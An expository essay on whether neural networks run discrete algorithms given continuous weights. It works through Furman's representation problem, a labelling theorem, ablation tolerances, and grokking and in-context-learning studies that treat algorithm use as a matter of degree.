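# Why smooth parameter-to-function maps leave no sharp boundary between distinct neural-network algorithms

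## The problem: continuous weights and discrete algorithms

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internals of trained neural networks to learn how they produce their outputs. Researchers often report that a network runs a particular algorithm, such as adding numbers by rotating points around a circle or simply recalling memorised answers. They treat these algorithms as separate items. But a network consists of numbers that can vary continuously, and a series of small changes to them can turn a network that runs one algorithm into one that runs another, with no clear point at which the switch happens. It is therefore unclear what researchers mean when they say that a network runs one algorithm rather than another.

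### Weights and functions

Each unit in a neural network multiplies each number it receives from earlier units by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple curve. The weights are adjustable, and a large language model has billions of them. The wiring, which stays fixed while the weights vary, is the architecture. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) formally defines an architecture as a differentiable map from weight settings to functions, and a network as an architecture together with one setting. "Function" here means only which output goes with which input, regardless of how the network computes it. The map from weight settings to functions is called the parameter-to-function map.

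The smallest useful example is a network with one unit, f(x) = v·tanh(wx + b), where tanh is an S-shaped curve and v, w and b are the weights. With v = 1, w = 1 and b = 0, the input 1 gives 0.7616. Raising w to 1.01 changes the output to 0.7658, and halving the change in w roughly halves the change in the output. Multiplication, addition and tanh have no jumps, so a chain of them has none either, however long it is. The same holds for their rates of change, so the map is smooth as well as continuous. For networks with a single hidden layer of tanh units, *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) proves the stronger result that, on any bounded region of inputs, the whole function and its derivatives up to any chosen order vary smoothly with the weights. Many networks replace tanh with max(0, z), which has a kink at zero, so their map is still continuous but only piecewise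 smooth.

All of this concerns the numerical scores that a network gives to possible answers. If a user takes the highest-scoring answer, that answer can change abruptly when two scores cross.

Training depends on the smoothness of the parameter-to-function map. A typical loss measures a network's error as the average squared gap between the right answer and the network's answer over n examples: L(w) = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f_w(xᵢ))². Gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. By the chain rule, the slope combines how the loss depends on the output with how the output depends on the weights, so calculating it requires the derivatives of the map. If the map were flat except for sudden jumps, the slope would be zero almost everywhere, and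 gradient descent would have no direction to move in.

### One function, two algorithms

Addition modulo a prime works like addition on a clock face. With the prime 113, 32 + 41 gives 73, while 100 + 50 wraps around to 150 − 113 = 37. A lookup table can do this by storing all 113 × 113 = 12,769 answers.

Trigonometry can also add numbers modulo 113. For any whole number k from 1 to 112, each number a corresponds to a point on a circle at the angle 2πka/113. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β do using only products and sums of sines and cosines. Each candidate answer c gets the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 for the correct c and lower for every other. Using several values of k at once widens the gap between the correct answer and the others.

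The table and the trigonometric method agree on all 12,769 questions, so they compute the same function. They are different algorithms because an algorithm is a procedure made up of distinct steps, and the two methods' steps have almost nothing in common.

Networks do learn the trigonometric algorithm. In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2026, Zach Furman recounts how a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) trains on a fraction of the possible sums. It soon gets all of those right while doing no better than chance on the rest. Much later, over a few thousand training steps, its accuracy on the unseen sums climbs from chance to nearly perfect. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined such a network and found the circle in its first layer, the trigonometric products in the middle and the cosine scores at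 the end. The weights from early in training show little of this structure. Because training changes the weights in small steps, the run approximates a continuous path from a network that memorises to one that does trigonometry.

A network's mechanism is the set of internal parts and interactions that produce its outputs. A circuit is a piece of that mechanism, a set of units and the weighted connections between them that does some identifiable job. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for instance, Chris Olah and colleagues traced a unit that responds to dog heads back to earlier units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Naming an algorithm also requires matching parts of the mechanism to steps of a procedure. *Algorithms for Neural Networks* (Morrison, 2024) gives a simple example. A network that turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10 might double the input and then add two,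 or it might add one and then double. On what Morrison calls the standard proposal, the network doubles first only if some intermediate part corresponds to 2x, and adds first only if some intermediate part corresponds to x + 1. Researchers check such matches by ablation, in which they remove or zero a part and measure how much the output depends on it.

Morrison points out that for the vast majority of networks nobody has found the parts that the standard proposal requires, perhaps because they do not exist, and that some philosophers and neuroscientists have concluded that networks do not implement algorithms at all. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) observes that one could also call the complete sequence of a network's weight matrices an algorithm, but then every network would trivially have one. It proposes instead that having an algorithm, in a useful sense, means having a description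 substantially more compact than the network itself. The trigonometric method for addition easily meets this requirement.

It matters which algorithm a network runs, mostly because tests cover only some of the inputs. Partway through training, the addition network got all the sums it had trained on right but could not do the others. Later in training, it could do both. Someone who knew the mechanism at each stage could have predicted this difference without testing the other sums. Such predictions assume that the question of which algorithm a network runs has an answer.

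### Furman's representation problem

Furman hypothesises that deep learning succeeds because it performs a tractable form of program synthesis, meaning a search for simple programs that explain the data. The theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, a scheme from the 1960s that considers every program consistent with the data and favours the short ones. No computer can carry this out, but Furman suspects that gradient descent reaches similar results by quite different means, and cites the addition network and InceptionV1 as direct evidence. The indirect evidence includes two findings: the same architecture will generalise from real labels and memorise random ones, and networks with different architectures tend to develop similar internal representations. Furman does not claim to have originated the idea and calls it a hypothesis throughout.

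A program here means a solution built from simple pieces that each operate on only a few inputs. The network's code already fits this definition, but it is uninformative because it is the same for every weight setting. Furman compares the architecture to an FPGA, a chip with a generic grid of logic blocks that an engineer configures into a specific circuit. In this comparison, the learned weights are the configuration. The problem arises because weights can vary continuously, while an FPGA has a finite number of configurations.

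The argument that Furman calls the representation problem then runs as follows.

1. Programs are discrete. Swap an addition for a subtraction, or flip a comparison, and the result is a different program whose behaviour may differ everywhere.
2. Weights are continuous, and the function that a network computes varies smoothly (or piecewise smoothly) with them.
3. Identifying the program with the function will not help. The lookup table and the trigonometric method share a function, and anyone who talks about learned programs wants to tell them apart. So which program a network runs has to depend on its weights.
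4. The natural idea is to divide the space of weight settings into regions. Every setting in region A runs program A, and every setting in region B runs program B.
5. Now take a setting that clearly runs A and one that clearly runs B, and suppose that A contains a subroutine that B lacks. Join them by a path, a continuous curve of weight settings that starts at t = 0 and ends at t = 1. The network's behaviour changes continuously all the way along. At what value of t did the subroutine go?

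Furman writes that "there is no canonical place to draw a line". If the network switched programs at one exact point, something would have to change discontinuously there, which a smooth map seems to rule out.

Such a path is easy to build. If the network initially outputs g(x) + s(x), where s(x) is the subroutine's contribution through its outgoing weights, then multiplying those weights by 1 − t changes the output to g(x) + (1 − t)s(x). At t = 0.5 the subroutine contributes half of what it did, and at t = 0.99 a hundredth. Someone who puts the boundary at 0.5 has to explain why it is not at 0.51. Still, the "seems" in Furman's wording matters, because smoothness is a property of the function, while the boundary is supposed to lie between mechanisms. Whether one bears on the other is a logical question that needs its own test.

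Furman presents this as an obstacle to the essay's own hypothesis. "Networks learn programs" can be a coherent scientific claim, Furman concludes, only if someone supplies a formal, geometric notion of a space of programs, which nobody has yet done. The essay only hints at where to look, namely at weight settings where part of the network is inactive and some changes to the weights have no effect. Furman credits the ideas about a resolution to the mathematician Daniel Murfet and Murfet's current and former students, including Will Troiani, James Clift, Rumi Salazar and Billy Snikkers.

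### Replies and earlier versions

In a comment on the essay, a reader whom Furman addresses as Artemy denied that continuity marks a key difference between networks and programs, since in practice computers always store weights with finite precision. This does undermine the strict mathematical form of the argument, because a stored path is a series of tiny steps rather than a curve. It weakens the puzzle much less, because the ancient paradox of the heap raises the same problem with discrete grains of sand. Ten thousand grains make a heap, and removing one never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. Philosophers of neuroscience had encountered the paradox in their own field well before this. In *Vagueness and Mechanistic Explanation Neuroscience*, Haueis (2013) looked for this kind of vagueness in neuroanatomy and asked how it becomes a problem of interest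 to working scientists.

Artemy also suggested leaving out programs and treating the hypothesis as one about simple functions. On this reading, a lookup table and a trigonometric method that compute the same function generalise in the same way, so the difference between them doesn't matter for generalisation. Furman replied that there is a third layer, an "effective program", between the weights and the function. Two weight settings can compute exactly the same function and still respond differently to further training, because gradient descent acts on the weights and the surroundings of the two settings differ. This is a good reason to include the middle layer, but it doesn't settle where one effective program stops and the next begins, and Furman concedes that making the term precise "is not obvious at all".

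Murfet's group had approached the same gap by studying programs. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) starts from the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program from a coded description. The codes are discrete, so there is "no nontrivial 'space' of programs". Clift and colleagues wondered whether this is true of computation itself or only of the classical model, because a code stored in a real machine never corresponds to one exact physical state. The magnetic memory fluctuates among many nearby states, and engineers count all of them as the same code.

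Their construction replaces each entry in a code with a probability distribution over the possible entries, and the machine draws afresh from that distribution every time it consults the entry. An instruction can then be "move left" with probability 1 − t and "move right" with probability t, so varying t from 0 to 1 gives a continuous path from one program to another. Ordinary programs sit at the corners of this space, where every distribution puts all its weight on a single entry. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) then related the structure of a Turing machine to the geometry around its corner, and reported that two algorithms with the same predictions can have different geometries. They acknowledge that there is no general formal definition of a program's "internal structure" to compare the geometry with, so their evidence consists of worked examples. Their space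 also contains the discrete programs by construction, an advantage that interpretability researchers lack because nobody has identified the corresponding points for a trained network.

The representation problem has several possible answers. Running an algorithm may be a matter of degree, so that a network halfway along the path partly runs A and partly runs B. Boundaries may exist at the special weight settings where some change to the weights stops affecting the function. Learning may separate the algorithms, either because training tends to produce some mechanisms rather than those in between or because networks that compute the same function differ in what they can learn next. In a network that feeds its own state back into itself, the boundary may lie where the long-run behaviour changes in kind. A and B may be one algorithm under two descriptions. Or the investigator may draw the line,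 by choosing a test and deciding how much error to accept.

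## What the argument proves and what it does not

Part of the representation problem is a theorem. It concerns labellings, where a labelling is a rule that assigns each weight setting one algorithm from a discrete list. Someone who thinks of algorithms as separate items will probably want a labelling to meet three demands along any path from a network that runs A to a network that runs B:

- It is complete: every weight setting on the path gets a label.
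- It is robust: a sufficiently small change to the weights never alters the label. How small may depend on the setting.
- It is not constant: the network at t = 0 gets label A and the network at t = 1 gets label B.

No labelling can meet all three conditions. Robustness is worth requiring because rounding and further training often change weights without noticeably changing anything the network does, and an algorithm's name would be of little use if such changes could make it wrong.

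### The proof

Suppose that changing t by 0.01 never changes the label, anywhere on the path. The label is A at t = 0, so after 100 such steps it is still A at t = 1.

The harder case is a safe margin that shrinks along the path. If the safe steps were 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, their sum would never exceed 1/9, and B might lie beyond that point. To rule this out, let s be the point where the unbroken run of A's from t = 0 ends (formally, the least upper bound of the points that the run reaches). By completeness, s has a label, and by robustness, the points within a short distance on either side share it. The points just before s have label A, so s and the points just after it do too. The run therefore can't end at s unless s is the end of the path, so every network on the path has label A, including the one at t = 1.

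In topology, a set is open if it contains a small margin around each of its points, and an interval is connected, meaning it is not the union of two disjoint non-empty open sets. Robustness makes both the set of A-points and the set of all other points open. Completeness makes the two sets fill the interval, so one of them must be empty. This holds for any number of labels.

The paradox of the heap can take the same form. *From Real Analysis to the Sorites* (2025) discusses a version in which cases such as people's heights correspond to points in the interval from 0 to 1. A word such as "short" divides the interval into two non-empty sets, the points it applies to and the rest. *Sorites without vagueness I* gives a more general result for any suitably connected space of stimuli whose effects depend only on the stimulus. Such a space must contain points where the effect varies in every neighbourhood,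 however small. This result does not depend on vague words, so a more precise definition of "algorithm" would not make the three demands compatible.

The theorem assumes very little about neural networks. It requires a continuous path between the two weight settings, and a straight line always provides one. It does not require derivatives, so it also applies to networks with kinks. The parameter-to-function map matters only for how much the networks on either side of a label change differ. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, show that this map is continuous for all the commonly used activation functions (the simple curves that units apply to their inputs). Near the point where the label changes, there are therefore two networks with different labels whose outputs on any chosen set of test inputs differ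 by less than any positive amount, however small.

### What can give way

We lose little by giving up one of the demands. If we label everything before t = 0.5 as A and everything after it as B, and leave t = 0.5 itself unlabelled, the labelling is robust wherever it applies. If we instead label t = 0.5 as B, the labelling is complete but not robust at that single point. In the full space of weights, the points of failure must form a wall, because every path from an A-network to a B-network has to cross it. But the wall can be infinitely thin, and a trained network would almost never sit exactly on it. The argument therefore does not show that A and B are the same algorithm.

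The theorem doesn't provide a reason to put the boundary in any particular place. Furman's complaint that no place for it is canonical is a separate claim, and nothing has proved it so far.

The proposed answers to the representation problem differ in what they give up. If running an algorithm is a matter of degree, each network gets a number that can change continuously, instead of a label. If the boundaries lie at special weight settings, or where a network's long-run behaviour changes in kind, the labelling is not robust at those settings. If learning separates the algorithms, networks that training never produces can go unlabelled, so the labelling is incomplete. If A and B are really one algorithm, the labelling is constant. If an investigator sets the boundary by choosing a test, the labelling is not robust at that boundary, or is incomplete if the test leaves some networks unclassified.

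The theorem holds for any number of labels, so adding a third label, "hybrid", for the middle of the path replaces one boundary with two. A hybrid network is one whose output depends on parts of two algorithms at once. *Events of Low Probability*, an essay on LessWrong, describes the same move in the old puzzle of a donkey that has to choose between two haystacks. According to the essay, the common suggestion that the donkey take some default action whenever it is undecided "simply pushes the decision one step back", because the donkey must then determine whether it is undecided.

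A middle category can still be useful, as research on image classifiers shows. The same three demands apply there, with inputs in place of weight settings. A classifier is robust at an input if it gives the same answer to everything within some distance ε of it. Engineers want this because tiny, deliberate changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that any classifier of real-valued inputs that gives more than one answer is not robust at some input, however small ε is. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, accept this and let the classifier refuse to answer. They calculate an upper limit on how fast each score can change as the input changes, and the network answers only if its top score would stay on top after the worst possible change within ε. Their definition doesn't count a switch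 from an answer to a refusal as a failure. Any two inputs that receive different answers are then more than ε apart.

Refusing to classify some inputs leaves fewer usable answers. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Leino and colleagues report that with ε = 1.58 their network gave a correct answer with a robustness guarantee for 63% of images. The same approach would work for algorithms. Leaving a wide stretch in the middle of the path unlabelled would prevent any small change from turning an A-network into a B-network. But a small change could still turn an A-network into an unlabelled one, and somebody would still have to decide how wide the stretch should be.

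### A fixed function with a changing mechanism

Furman argues informally that because the function a network computes changes continuously, there is no point at which its mechanism could suddenly switch. This doesn't follow, because the mechanism can change while the function stays exactly the same.

A small network that computes |x|, the size of a number without its sign, shows how. Write relu(z) for max(0, z), and call a unit that computes it a rectifier. The network has one rectifier that receives x, another that receives −x, and a direct connection from the input to the output. Its output is

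f(x) = (1 + t)·relu(x) + (1 − t)·relu(−x) − t·x.

If x is positive, the second rectifier gives zero and the output is (1 + t)x − tx = x. If x is negative, the first rectifier gives zero and the output is (1 − t)|x| + t|x| = |x|. So the network computes |x| for every value of t from 0 to 1.

At t = 0 the direct connection has weight zero, and the network adds the outputs of the two rectifiers. The first handles positive numbers and the second handles negative numbers. At t = 1 the second rectifier has weight zero, and the network computes 2·relu(x) − x, doubling the positive part of x and subtracting x itself. For x = 3 the first procedure gives 3 + 0 and the second gives 6 − 3. For x = −3 they give 0 + 3 and 0 − (−3). The two procedures give the same answers but use different steps and different parts of the network.

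Between the two ends, the output for negative numbers depends on both the second rectifier and the direct connection. At x = −1 the first rectifier contributes nothing, and the other two parts always add up to 1:

| t | From the second rectifier | From the direct connection | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |
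| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The function does not change along this path, so the smoothness of the parameter-to-function map would not help refute a claim that the network switched algorithms abruptly at t = 0.37.

The |x| network is one example among many. Petersen and colleagues point out that if the weights and biases of a network's last layer are all zero, the output is zero whatever the earlier weights are. They also prove that nearly identical functions may require very different weights. In one construction, the functions get closer and closer to zero everywhere while their steepness grows without limit. Steep functions need large weights, so any weights that produce them must also grow without limit. The size of a change in the function is therefore a poor guide to the size of the change in the weights.

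### Repairing the argument

The argument needs a premise about mechanisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes a circuit as a graph that shows how a network's components causally interact. Researchers study these interactions by recording units' activations (the numbers that units pass on) and by intervening on units, for example through ablation. Activations result from the same multiplications, additions and simple curves as the output, so they also vary continuously with the weights. If an intervention holds a unit at zero, as in ablation, or at any other fixed value, the network is still a chain of these operations, so its output still varies continuously with the weights.

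However many tests of this kind an investigator runs, the numerical results all vary continuously along the path. If every network on the path has a label and the labels are not all the same, the theorem guarantees that the label changes somewhere. Near that point, two networks have different labels but almost identical test results. This version of the argument is valid, and it applies to the |x| network even though the function never changes.

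At x = −1, ablating the second rectifier changes the output from 1 to t, an error of 1 − t. Ablating the direct connection changes the output from 1 to 1 − t, an error of t. Both errors vary smoothly with t, and neither marks a point where the network switches from one algorithm to the other.

To get a boundary from these numbers, an investigator has to choose a tolerance, the largest error at which a network still counts as matching an algorithm. The second algorithm doesn't use the second rectifier, so a reasonable test is whether the network's error stays within the tolerance when that rectifier is removed. The network passes from t = 0.9 onwards if the tolerance is 0.1, but only from t = 0.99 if it is 0.01. The first algorithm doesn't use the direct connection, and the same test applied to that connection puts the algorithm's end at t = 0.1 or t = 0.01 respectively. Networks between the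 two algorithms' limits are hybrids.

Where each algorithm begins and ends also depends on the range of inputs. At x = −10 all the errors are ten times larger, so with a tolerance of 0.1 the second algorithm now begins at t = 0.99. If the tolerance is large enough, the two algorithms overlap. For example, if the investigator accepts errors of up to 0.6 at x = −1, the first algorithm lasts until t = 0.6 while the second begins at t = 0.4, and the networks in between count as both.

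Real tests can also assign several algorithms to one network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows experimentally that the field's criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation of a given behaviour. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also be causally aligned with the same network, meaning that their states matched the network's states under the test's criteria. The theorem assumes that each network gets one label, but these results suggest that the usual tests may fail to pick one out even for one fixed setting of the weights.

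### Properties that jump

The repaired argument shows that outputs, activations and responses to ablation do not jump at a boundary. It doesn't rule out sharp boundaries, because a quantity can vary smoothly while some property of it changes abruptly.

The sign of a number is a simple example. The quantity 2t − 1 rises steadily from −1 to 1 as t goes from 0 to 1, but its sign changes exactly at t = 0.5. The number of solutions to an equation can also jump, however slowly the equation changes. The equation x² = c has no real solutions when c is negative, one when c is zero and two when c is positive.

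The rank of a matrix is closer to what happens in a network. Rank is the number of independent input directions that survive when a layer multiplies its input by its weights. Suppose a layer turns the pair (a, b) into (a, s·b), where s is a weight. When s = 0.001, a later layer can recover b by multiplying by 1,000, but when s = 0, no later layer can recover it. The rank is 2 for every non-zero s and drops to 1 at zero, even though the layer's outputs at s = 0.001 and s = 0 differ by only a thousandth of b.

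The |x| network also has a boundary of this kind. The number of parts with nonzero outgoing weight is two at t = 0 and t = 1, and three everywhere in between. This count doesn't depend on a choice of tolerance.

None of these examples conflicts with the theorem, because each property fails to be robust exactly where it jumps. An arbitrarily small change in s raises the rank from 1 to 2. Likewise, an arbitrarily small increase in t from zero brings the direct connection into use. If the number of parts in use defined the algorithm, the two-rectifier algorithm would therefore exist only at t = 0. Most researchers would want a definition less sensitive to such small changes.

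Furman's inference from a sharp boundary to a forbidden discontinuity therefore fails. Continuity rules out only a boundary where the network's measurable behaviour, internal or external, jumps. Anyone who proposes a different kind of boundary has to explain why one particular property should define the algorithm, since there are always many candidates. For example, the sign of 2t − 1 changes at t = 1/2 and the sign of 3t − 1 changes at t = 1/3, and smoothness gives no reason to prefer either property.

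Some older work on recurrent networks, which feed their state back into themselves, shows how researchers can introduce such jumps without meaning to. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Giles and colleagues (1992) and Omlin and Giles (1996) sorted a network's hidden activations into groups and treated each group as one state of a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states. The activations vary continuously with the weights, but the automaton can change abruptly when a change in the weights moves an activation into a different group. Where that happens depends partly on how the researcher sorted the activations.

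### Discrete answers

In practice, many networks give discrete outputs. A classifier, for example, reports the class with the highest score, and the point where the reported class changes might seem to mark a boundary between algorithms.

For a single input, there is a sharp point at which a classifier's answer changes as its weights move along a path. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) defines a classifier's confidence in a class as the score for that class minus the highest score for any other. This confidence changes continuously with the weights, and the answer flips when the confidence passes through zero.

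When one yes-or-no network is gradually blended into another, the answer flips at different points for different inputs. A wider network can hold the two side by side and add their outputs, weighted by 1 − t and t. If the first gives an input the score u and the second gives it v, the combined score is (1 − t)u + tv, and a positive score means yes. As t rises from 0 to 1, an input with u = 3 and v = −1 flips to no at t = 0.75, one with u = 1 and v = −1 at 0.5, and one with u = 1 and v = −3 at 0.25. An input with u = 1 and v = 2 never flips.

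With many inputs, the flips can be scattered along the whole path. There are 12,769 possible sums modulo 113, so each flip changes the network's overall accuracy by less than 0.008 of a percentage point. The first flip is a poor place to mark a change of algorithm when inputs vary continuously. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) defines the decision region of a class as the set of inputs for which that class has the highest score. Changing the weights moves the borders between these regions, and inputs right next to a moving border can flip almost immediately. The last flip is also a poor choice, because it depends on which inputs one includes.

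When two algorithms compute the same function, there may be no flips. Suppose the |x| network answers yes if its output is greater than 2. Then its answer for each x stays the same from t = 0 to t = 1.

Computer engineers once had a similar disagreement about hardware. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores a bit by settling into one of two stable states. If one input drives it into the first state and another drives it into the second, then by continuity some input in between keeps it from settling into either. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, recalls in notes on a Microsoft page that people were very hard to convince of this in the early 1970s. They seemed to think that continuity didn't apply to a device with only discrete stable states. In *Buridan's Principle* (2016), Lamport argues more generally that nothing can guarantee a discrete decision within a fixed time if the input can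 take a continuous range of values.

### Finite precision

A computer can finish comparing two stored scores because the scores have a limited number of digits. The weights also have a limited number of digits, as a reader of Furman's essay objected, so strictly speaking the theorem no longer applies. Stored weight settings are isolated points, so any sufficiently small change leaves a setting the same, and every labelling counts as robust.

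But robustness to changes smaller than one rounding step is worthless, because no two available settings are that close. A useful robustness claim must cover a move to the next available setting. If such a move never changes the label, the easy version of the proof shows that the label is the same at both ends of the path, since a finite number of steps connects them. So a complete labelling that starts with A and ends with B must change between two neighbouring settings. This fits the general condition in *Sorites without vagueness I* that very small differences can leave the label unchanged everywhere only if the definition of "very small" breaks the space into disconnected pieces. Rounding breaks up the space in this way only if "very small" means smaller than a single step.

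In the standard 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are only about 0.00000006 apart. If t is stored in this format and the label of the |x| network changes somewhere in that range, the errors from ablation at x = −1 differ by only about that much between the last network labelled A and the first labelled B. Rounding is no reason to put the boundary between these two values of t rather than any other neighbouring pair. Switching to the 64-bit format would insert more than 500 million new values between them, and someone would have to decide which of those networks run A.

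## The view that a network can run an algorithm to a degree

We can avoid that decision by asking how much of each algorithm a network runs, instead of which one it runs. The network then has a share for each algorithm, a number from 0 to 1, instead of a single label. Shares can change continuously along a path, so the theorem about labellings doesn't apply to them. If A's share falls continuously from 1 to 0, it passes through every value in between, and nobody has to choose the point where A stops.

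Experiments on two kinds of task suggest that trained networks don't always run one algorithm or the other. If so, saying that a network runs an algorithm to a degree is more than a change of wording.

### Grokking

The addition network gets unseen sums right only long after it gets the training sums right. Alethea Power and colleagues, who first reported this kind of late jump in accuracy, called it grokking. Judged by accuracy alone, the network seems to switch from memorising sums to computing them with trigonometry.

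Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that the change inside the network is gradual. They trained a transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113, using weight decay, a common setting that pulls every weight towards zero. The finished network used the trigonometric method with waves of five frequencies, given by k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Deleting these five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved it.

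They then looked for the same frequencies in copies of the network saved earlier in training. A Fourier transform rewrites the network's scores for all pairs of numbers as a sum of waves. The trigonometric method puts its scores into waves at the five frequencies, whereas a memorised table should spread its scores over all of them. This difference gave Nanda and colleagues two measures:

- Restricted loss is the network's loss when only a constant and the waves in a + b at the five frequencies remain. It is low if the trigonometric part can do the task without help.
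- Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when only the five frequencies are missing. It is low if the network can get those sums right from memory.

Training fell into three periods:

| Training steps | Period | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
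| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, a user would have noticed no change, because the network still got the training sums right and most of the others wrong. But the rising excluded loss means that its correct answers depended more and more on the five frequencies. Accuracy on the unseen sums jumped only later, while weight decay was removing what remained of the memorised answers. At step 5,000 the network relied on both methods, and these measurements give no reason to call either one the algorithm it was really running.

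Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a reason for the shift. Larger scores for the right answers lower the training loss, but weight decay penalises large weights, so training favours whichever circuit produces larger scores from weights of the same size. Unlike the trigonometric circuit, a memorising circuit needs larger weights as the training set grows. Training should therefore favour the memorising circuit when the training set is small and the trigonometric circuit when it is large, with neither favoured at some size in between.

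Varma and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 20 training-set sizes near that one, between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least six of the 200 networks finished with middling accuracy on unseen sums, including one that reached 83%. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking and attribute it to a roughly even mixture of the two circuits. These networks are the best argument that a network can run an algorithm to a degree, because their mixture lasted to the end of training. But six is a small number, and Varma and colleagues guess that many of these networks would have generalised fully with more training. They also admit that their explanation is incomplete, since grokking sometimes happens without weight decay.

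Researchers still accept the main account. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a trigonometric circuit that grows gradually before behaviour visibly changes. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies the same kind of wave-like features in a simpler network without attention layers. There is also no sign that mixtures of memorising and generalising are a narrow bottleneck. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that the number of states accessible to a network does not collapse between the two.

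Other recent work complicates the idea of a share. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examines networks trained on labels so noisy that they got only 0.40% of sums right. Their weights still contained waves lined up roughly as the trigonometric method requires, and idealised networks built from the positions of these waves got 95.8% right. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. But the researchers supplied clean waves for the idealised networks, so the 95.8% measures how much of the method can be recovered from the weights, which may be far more than the original networks used to produce their output.

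Counting the units involved wouldn't reliably measure the degree to which a network runs an algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) finds that the same trigonometric computation can occupy a small group of units or nearly all of them, depending on the training procedure.

A forum post, *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*, concludes that a network can build two algorithms at once while its output depends almost entirely on one. The post dates the start of the trigonometric circuit to roughly the beginning of training, which is slightly earlier than Nanda and colleagues' measurements support, because the network did not use the five frequencies for the first 1,400 steps. One commenter rejected the idea that a network can run a mixture of algorithms. Under this commenter's strict definition, networks run the same algorithm only if they share their intermediate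 representations, so adding any elementary piece of circuitry creates a new algorithm. The network would then pass through dozens of algorithms during training. This definition removes the need to say how much of each algorithm a network is running, but the original difficulty returns on a smaller scale, because each piece of circuitry also grows gradually and someone has to decide when it is present.

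### In-context learning

Language models can often pick up a task from examples in their input without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. A model might recognise a task it saw in training, or it might work out the task from the examples alone. The first strategy does better on familiar tasks and the second on new ones, so researchers can use a network's outputs to tell how much it relies on each.

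Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain is a table that gives the probability of each next state from the current one. Each chain had ten states, and the number of chains in training ranged from 4 to 2,048. Park and colleagues described four algorithms for this task, which differ in two ways. An algorithm either estimates which training chains probably produced the sequence and uses their memorised probabilities (retrieval), or works out the probabilities from the sequence alone (inference). It also counts either single states or pairs of neighbouring states. After 3, 7, 3, 7, 3, for example, inference from single states favours another 3, while inference from pairs favours 7, because 7 has always followed 3.

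If p₁ to p₄ are the four algorithms' predictions, the shares are the numbers w₁ to w₄ that bring

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄

as close as possible to the network's own predictions. No share can be negative, and they have to add up to 1. The fits were almost perfect in every setting. With 64 training chains, the network first inferred from single counts and then from pairs. After about 1,000 steps, retrieval from pairs slowly took over, because it predicts the training chains better.

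Park and colleagues calculated these shares using only sequences from the training chains, yet the shares predicted how the network's performance on new chains would improve and later get worse. This is good evidence that the shares describe something real about the network. They also varied systematically with the training conditions. Retrieval dominated when there were few training chains and inference when there were many. A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before inference from pairs appeared, presumably because it had more room to memorise.

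Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, went further and predicted the shares from a formula. They used three tasks: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, linear regression and classification. In each task, the memorising strategy assumes that the current problem is one of those from training. The generalising strategy assumes only that it comes from the same broad distribution. Wurgaft and colleagues treat the shares as the confidence that a rational learner would have in each strategy, given the evidence so far and a preference for simplicity. The memorising strategy's share is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

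η = γN^(1−α)·ΔL − C.

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much better the memorising strategy predicts the training data. C is a penalty for its extra complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. The memorising share is 0.12 when η is −2, 0.5 when η is 0, and 0.88 when η is 2. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the evidence from better predictions, so the network mostly generalises. As N grows, the evidence can outweigh the penalty, and the network then mostly memorises. With more training tasks there is more to memorise, so this shift happens later.

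The formula has three adjustable constants: α, γ and one that sets how heavily complexity counts. With these fitted, it closely predicted the networks' outputs without using their weights. On average, it explained 97% of the variation in the regression outputs, its agreement with the classification outputs was 0.92, and its rank correlation with the urn outputs was 0.97. Labelling each network by its larger share would preserve only the point when η passes zero and discard the rest of what the formula predicts.

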